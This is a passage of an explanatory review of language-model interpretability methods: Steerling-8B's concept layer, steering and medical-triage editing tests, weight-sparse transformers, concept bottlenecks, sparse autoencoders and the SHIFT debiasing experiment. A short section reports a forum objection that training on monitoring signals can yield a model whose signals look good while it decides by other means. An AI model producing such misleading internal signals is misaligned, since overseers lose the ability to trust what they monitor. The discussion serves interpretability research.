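The discovered concepts are harder to interpret than the labelled ones because they get their names only after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) identifies each one from the tokens it most promotes. Examples include British spelling, the word "you" in six languages and broken Unicode characters. A language model rated the clarity of most concepts' tokens at about 7 to 8 out of 10 for both kinds. But on a measure calculated from Steerling-8B's vectors, labelled concepts mostly scored between 0.35 and 0.45 and discovered ones between 0.20 and 0.30.

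Naming concepts this way is itself a post-hoc method, and Guide Labs points out that such methods are ambiguous because one set of activations can be split up in many ways. The discovered concepts are ambiguous in a similar way. To save memory, Guide Labs restricted all 101,196 discovered concept vectors to a 256-dimensional space, so many different combinations of concepts can add up to the same û. The combination that Steerling outputs is only one possible description.

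There is better evidence that the labelled concepts resemble their names. Steerling detects them in new text with an AUC of 96.2%, according to the February announcement. A language model also compared each concept's name with the tokens that its vector most promotes, and gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5. No loss directly trains the vectors to match the names, but correct labels in training affected the match. In a smaller model, the rating was about 3.7 when the model kept receiving correct labels half the time, and near 2.6 when they were phased out completely during pretraining.

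All four of the technical report's interpretability measures improved with compute in the small models. But three of them track things that training directly encourages, such as predicting the labels or relying less on the residual, so it isn't surprising that larger models do better at these. None of the four tests whether a concept responds to something irrelevant in the text.

### Whether the concepts have causal force

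A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model on concept labels may make it look interpretable even if the concepts do not affect its decisions. The post compares this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model on the signals that people use to monitor it. The worry is that the model learns to produce signals that look good while making its decisions in some other way.

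The objection is wrong in one sense, because editing a concept in the layer changes the output by a known amount. But an edit can have a predictable effect even if the concept was irrelevant to the output before the edit. Since the residual restores h exactly, the concept activations in an ordinary run could be quite different without changing the output.

Guide Labs' main evidence against the objection is that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This shows that the concepts carry most of the information needed for those tasks. It doesn't show how much of that information the labelled concepts carry, because the discovered concepts were still there. Removing the discovered concepts as well would test this more directly.

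The company also presents tests of whether users can steer the output towards a chosen concept. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A language model rated the outputs from 0 to 2. Steering raised the average rating for expressing the concept from 0.015 to 0.783 but lowered the average rating for text quality from 1.633 to 1.371.

The technical report includes a comparison with describing the concept in the prompt. The comparison uses 72 concepts and the same kind of ratings. The last column gives the harmonic mean of the two average ratings.

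| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting, after pretraining | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, steering expressed concepts more strongly than prompting did but damaged the text more. About a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength the researchers tried. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering. This helped, but the combined score was still no better than prompting's before that training.

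These results are weak evidence about the model's ordinary reasoning. The effect of an edit in the concept layer can be calculated exactly, but Madsen and colleagues strengthen a concept by adding its vector inside the transformer, at several layers before the concept layer. The additional training rewarded the model for responding to the added vector by activating the concept and favouring words associated with it. Success shows that the model learned this response, but not that the concept drove its outputs before anyone intervened.

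To suppress a concept, Guide Labs pushes the transformer in the opposite direction and lowers the scores of the words the concept promotes. The second step would make those words less likely regardless of why the model favoured them. *Alignment Without Retraining* (Guide Labs, 2026) demonstrates suppression on harmful outputs, including instructions for explosive devices. That may be useful for safety, but an output filter for certain words could have a similar effect.

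### An outside test on medical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing Steerling's concepts could correct its mistakes. They gave the model 400 medical cases, of which 144 needed urgent attention, and it recognised only 51 of those.

For each case, they then chose the 20 concepts whose activations best separated caught hazards from missed ones, and changed those activations. As a control, they did the same with random concepts. The table covers the 132 hazards that a physician wrote for the study. The model had initially missed 85 of them and caught 47.

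| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to high values from caught cases | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 |

Every edit in the table caused more missed hazards than it corrected, and editing hazard concepts did no better than editing random ones. Switching hazard concepts off also corrected about as many misses as switching them on, although the two edits should have had opposite effects if these concepts represented danger and drove the answers.

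The test has several limitations. The researchers apparently sampled Steerling's answers with some randomness, so some answers might have changed without any edit. Guide Labs had released Steerling as a base model, without training it to follow instructions. The researchers used a keyword search to judge whether each answer recognised the hazard. Basu and colleagues describe the concept library as medical, but only about 8% of it covers medicine, so some hazards may have had no suitable concept to edit.

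The result still counts against the claim that built-in concepts make errors easy to correct. One of the post-hoc methods did better on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers calculated a direction in the model's activations that separated caught hazards from missed ones, then pushed the activations along it. At the highest strength they tried, this corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and lost 4 of 65 caught ones. The success is modest, and the comparison is rough because the models differ, but the method required no special training.

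### The unreadable transformer

Even if every concept had the right name and a strong effect, Steerling's explanation would cover only what happens after the transformer has produced h. The concept loss changes what the transformer learns, since h has to contain enough information to predict the concept labels, but it doesn't require the computation in the 32 layers that produce h to be interpretable.

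A shortcut could therefore stay hidden, as in the marker example. If notes from one hospital in the training text are usually about pneumonia, the transformer could learn to activate a "pneumonia" concept whenever the hospital's name appears. The concept loss would reward this, because most of those notes would carry the pneumonia label.

Ismail and colleagues use integrated gradients to trace the activation of a Steerling concept back to the input words, which might expose this problem by highlighting the hospital's name. That makes Steerling easier to audit than it would be with a concept list alone. But someone has to run the check, and the result approximates what happened inside the transformer.

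Guide Labs' technical report includes no evaluation on a shifted test set, and Basu and colleagues did not look for shortcuts. Existing datasets would make such a test fairly easy. In CivilComments, for example, mentions of social groups are a shortcut for recognising toxic comments. Steerling's library contains 38 labels for demographic references, so researchers could train a toxicity classifier on its concepts and see whether these labels reveal the shortcut. They could then remove the demographic concepts and measure whether accuracy improves on comments where the shortcut fails. Comparing the result with that of a linear probe on h would show whether the concept layer had helped.

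### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI researchers have instead tried to make the inside of the transformer readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights after each training step and setting almost all the others to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections for a person to follow.

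They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. They removed as many parts of the network as possible while keeping performance on the task at a set level, and replaced each removed part's activity with its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones they found in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

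In the simple quotation-mark circuit, one neuron in an early layer detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where the model has to close it. This explanation covers the steps from input to output, which Steerling's concept layer leaves out.

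It can also reveal a flaw before anyone has seen it cause an error. Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average, an idea that a concept named "nested list" would not have given them. They used long lists to make the model fail, and the same method worked on ordinary models of similar ability.

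Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, a much larger overhead than Steerling's. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Larger models offered a better balance between ability and circuit size, but even the largest were far smaller than Steerling, which has 8 billion parameters. The researchers also tried connecting a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that changes to a readable circuit carry over to the ordinary model, but these results are preliminary.

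## Interpretable layers added to trained language models

Adding a readable layer to a trained language model takes much less compute than training a model around one, as Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B. A concept bottleneck uses a list of concepts chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features from the model's activations, and people or other language models name them afterwards.

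### Scoring concepts in text

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) builds text classifiers on two older language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. It follows the label-free method for images but replaces CLIP with a model that turns texts into vectors. ChatGPT supplies the concepts, such as "overpriced" and "unappetizing food" for negative Yelp reviews, and a text's score for a concept is the dot product of the text's vector and the concept's vector.

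Sun and colleagues add a correction step that sets a concept's score to 0 if the score is negative or if ChatGPT wrote the concept for a class other than the text's. They also train the language model along with the concept layer instead of freezing it, and the final layer uses only positive scores.

The table gives accuracy with RoBERTa. SST2 contains film reviews, AG News has four news topics and DBpedia has 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry.

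| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| Concept bottleneck without correction | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| Concept bottleneck with correction | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |

With the correction, the bottleneck loses almost no accuracy, but the correction uses each review's true class. If a positive review says that the tacos were great but overpriced, the training score for "overpriced" becomes 0. Every negative concept gets a 0 for every positive review, so the easiest way to reproduce the scores is to predict the class first. The score for "overpriced" may then partly reflect whether the review is negative. VLG-CBM's "bird pizza" concepts worked for a similar reason. Retraining Sun's models with random words in place of the concepts would show how much of their accuracy depends on the concepts.

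There is some evidence that the scores measure the concepts they are named after. People rated how well each name fitted the texts that scored highest for it, and the average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier design. But these texts were the clearest examples of each concept, so the ratings provide little evidence about weaker scores. Sun and colleagues also deleted the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp model, which changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. Another language model labeled 79% of those reviews as clearly describing something overpriced. The other 21% could reflect leakage or mistakes by the labeling model.

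All of these accuracy figures come from ordinary test sets, and one possible shortcut in the Yelp data is already known. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which a sentiment classifier based on LLaMA 2 learned to associate food with positive reviews. A bottleneck could hide the same mistake under a concept such as "good breakfast options", which is on Sun's list. The explanation would still look sensible even if any mention of breakfast raised the concept's score.

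### What the unlabelled neurons carry

A list of concepts can't contain everything a model needs to write text. For text generation, Sun and colleagues therefore place a layer of unlabelled neurons beside the concept layer. A linear layer uses both to score each possible next token:

token scores = W_c × (concept scores) + W_u × (unlabelled neurons) + constants

In the main experiments with Llama 3 8B, the concepts were the classes of each dataset, so the news model had four concepts. The unlabelled neurons had to carry nearly everything else, including grammar, names and facts. They could also carry the topic itself, which would leave the concept scores with little influence.

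To prevent this, Sun and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unlabelled neurons, while training those neurons to make the classifier give every concept the same probability. They test the result by setting one concept score to 100 and the others to 0, then checking whether the generated text belongs to the chosen class. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower is better.

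| Measure | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the chosen class, without this training | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Text in the chosen class, with this training | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3 | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |
| Perplexity, concept model with this training | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |

The large improvement in control suggests that the unlabelled neurons had contained information about the topic. Sun and colleagues consider the differences in perplexity too small to matter, although perplexity almost doubled on Yelp.

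Even with this training, explanations of individual words are limited. A high "sports" score can explain why the model favours sporting words, but not why it named one team rather than another. If the model has learned a false association about that team, the association is probably in the unlabelled part.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts. It is a small network trained to copy a language model's activations through a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. If x is the vector at some point in the model, then

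z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which gives each feature an activation in z. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each active feature by its own direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second rewards keeping few features active. Newer versions often replace the second term with a fixed number of active features or a learned threshold for each feature.

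The method assumes that a language model gives each feature a direction and uses only a few at once, which lets it represent many more features than its vectors have numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with 73,728 features, or 32 for every number in the original vector. Google's newer Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders come in versions that average about 10–20, 30–60 or 60–150 active features, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

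### The reconstruction error

The copy always differs from the original vector, and the difference is the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. One of Korznikov's best autoencoders, with 160 features active on average, accounted for 85% of the variance in Gemma's activations and left the other 15% as error.

Replacing x with x̂ gives the rest of the model a different input, which may change its answer. Even a small error can change the answer if it falls in a direction that a later layer uses. Suppose x is (10, 1), x̂ is (10, −0.2), and a later layer answers "yes" when the second number is positive. The squared length of the error is only 1.4% of the squared length of x, but the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

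The usual way to measure the damage is to compare the language-modelling loss when the model uses the original vectors, the copies or zeros. The copies can score well on this scale and still make the model substantially worse. For example, if the loss were 2.0 with the original vectors, 10.0 with zeros and 2.4 with the copies, the copies would cause only 5% of the damage that zeros cause, but the geometric mean probability the model gives the correct tokens would fall by a third.

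*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters, could match verbs to their subjects, as in "the parents are". The paper's autoencoders left between 1% and 15% of the variance unexplained. Removing this unexplained part from the main vectors that pass between layers severely disrupted the model and limited its best performance on the task.

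For edits, there is a simple way to avoid the damage. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the formula. If z′ contains the edited activations, then

x′ = W_dec z′ + b_dec + e = x + W_dec (z′ − z)

With no edit, z′ equals z and the model behaves exactly as before. But the computation still includes the error, which nobody has explained. Steerling's residual has the same role.

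As with Steerling, an edit that works doesn't prove that the model normally uses the edited feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit direction with two parts. The first tracked a concept but had no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first to the second, which changed the answer through a route the model had not been using.

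### Features found in random networks

People judge autoencoders largely by whether their features have clear meanings. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this criterion in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training autoencoders on untrained language models.

The experiments used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions, random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced the trained weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description based on text that activated the feature. The language model then received new text with certain words marked and used the description to judge whether those were the words that activated the feature.

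In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. A third version, which received a new random vector each time the same word appeared, scored close to chance.

The features of the random networks explain how this can happen. One responded to the word "papers" and another to "small". Random weights scramble a word's vector but can leave it recognisable, so an autoencoder can still find features for individual words. The description "papers" then correctly describes the input text, but not anything the network has learned.

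Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented more abstract ideas, while features in random models remained tied to one or a few words. They claim only that average interpretability scores can't show that autoencoders succeed on trained models, not that autoencoders fail on them. They also cite work on chess, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

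Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, they kept each feature's direction close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. This version scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. It was also about as good for editing facts, such as changing the country a model associates with Paris without changing the language it associates with the city.

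A cosine similarity of 0.8 still leaves considerable room for learning. When the directions were completely fixed, the score for editing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of autoencoders.

In another experiment, they created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common features. If real models behave similarly, a shortcut that appears in only a small share of texts could easily be missing from the list of features.

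### Probes on 113 datasets

A more practical test is whether autoencoder features help with a task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on these features with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. Each autoencoder probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The ordinary probes used the model's activations directly and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

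For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on test data, once with the autoencoder probes among the options and once without. The autoencoder probes were picked for 14 datasets, but including them slightly lowered average test performance. The probes also didn't help on average when there were few training examples or the classes were unbalanced. When some training labels were wrong, ordinary logistic regression did better.

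Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight tasks on altered data, such as text in another language. The ordinary probes again tended to do better. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in French sentences. The best feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad, and only the French test revealed this.

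They then tried to improve the probes on three of these tasks by removing features that a language model had labeled irrelevant. This raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of them, much less than the altered data had lowered it. Most of the failure therefore seemed to come from features that were relevant but too narrow.

The features did reveal a shortcut in one dataset, where the task was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. A feature with an AUC of 0.82 responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers checked the data and found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. People hope interpretable features will lead to discoveries like this one, which nobody had told the autoencoder to look for.

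An ordinary probe could have led to the same discovery. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran one over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. Running the probe took extra work, whereas descriptions of the autoencoder's features were already available online. The researchers also point out that an autoencoder can list several shortcuts separately, while a single probe mixes them together. But the descriptions aren't always reliable, and one feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

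Researchers at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the autoencoder's win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline matters but may not explain every disagreement between studies. They also note that a reusable set of features can help people explore a model before they know what to look for, which a probe for one chosen task can't do.

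### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The strongest result in favour of autoencoders comes from Marks and colleagues, who trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M to separate professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every training example right by learning gender instead of profession.

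Their repair method is called SHIFT:

1. They trained autoencoders on the activations of every layer.
2. They estimated how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were set to zero. Testing every feature separately would have taken too long, so they used gradients to approximate the changes.
3. This left 67 influential features. A person looked at text that activated each one and at the words it made more likely, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession. Some, for example, promoted words associated with women.
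4. They set those 55 features to zero inside the language model. In a second version, they then trained the classifier further on the same biased data.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so a classifier that relied only on gender would be right about the profession half the time. The second column gives the share of predictions that matched gender, and 50% is ideal.

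| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Predictions matching gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data (ideal) | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

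SHIFT with further training closed about 96% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between the original and the ideal classifier. Removing individual neurons did much less, even with the help of balanced data. When the researchers used balanced data instead of human judgement to choose which 55 autoencoder features to remove, profession accuracy was the same but worst-group accuracy was lower, at 62.9%.

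Further training did not bring the shortcut back, even though gender still predicted every label and the shortcut had returned that way in the Waterbirds bottleneck. This may be because SHIFT removes features throughout the network, which leaves the classifier less information about gender.

The task was also favourable because gender is an obvious shortcut. A reader can easily tell that a feature for "she" and "her" has nothing to do with being a nurse, but the writing style of a particular hospital would be much harder to recognise in a list of features. Removing a feature also may not remove all the information it seems to represent. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a problem called absorption, in which a specialised feature takes over part of a broader one. For example, a "female" feature might not activate on the word "actress" because a separate "actress" feature already carries that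 information.

Someone with balanced data could have used a simpler method, such as retraining the last layer. SHIFT's advantage is that a person's judgement replaces the missing examples.

Kocak and colleagues removed shortcuts from text classifiers without making the classifiers easier to read, so at least on the tasks they tested, removing a shortcut did not require a readable model. Their method needs concept labels, so they used GPT-4o to label each review with a concept, such as food. They trained on reviews whose concepts were strongly linked to positive or negative labels. They froze the language model and trained a small network to remove concept information from its output. A second network had to rebuild the original output, which limited how much other information the first one removed. On reviews where concepts no longer predicted the label, the method improved F1 by about 10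 points for film reviews and 2 for Yelp.

### Evidence from larger models

Marks's experiment used a model about 100 times smaller than the 6.9-billion-parameter one in Heap's study, and many models in use today are larger still. Larger collections of autoencoders are now public. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides them for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) suggested using them to study jailbreaks and cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from its internal state. *Qwen-Scope* (May 2026) added autoencoders for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including some that use only part of their network for each token. It argues that the features are useful for developing models as well as explaining them.

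Having these tools doesn't show that SHIFT works at this size. A larger model may represent gender in many more ways, and a person who could review 67 features might have to review thousands. Language models could do some of the reviewing, but they would rely on feature descriptions, which can be wrong, as the one for Italy was.

The negative results are more likely to hold for other models. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B, and Korznikov and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B. Heap and colleagues found that interpretability scores distinguished trained from random networks less clearly in larger models, so a high score may mean even less for a large model.

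Recent comparisons of ways to control a model support the same conclusion. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of methods for making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Adding a direction calculated directly from the model's activations scored 84.5, while a similar method using autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods were applied at different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole difference.

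Researchers disagree about sparse autoencoders, sometimes within the same group. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a 2025 report in which a Google DeepMind team announced negative results on practical tasks and gave autoencoder research a lower priority. Several members of that team later worked on Gemma Scope 2. With its new autoencoders, someone could repeat the profession experiment on a model nearly 400 times larger than Pythia-70M. The experiment would be a better test with a less obvious shortcut than gender, especially if the people reviewing the features didn't know what the shortcut was.
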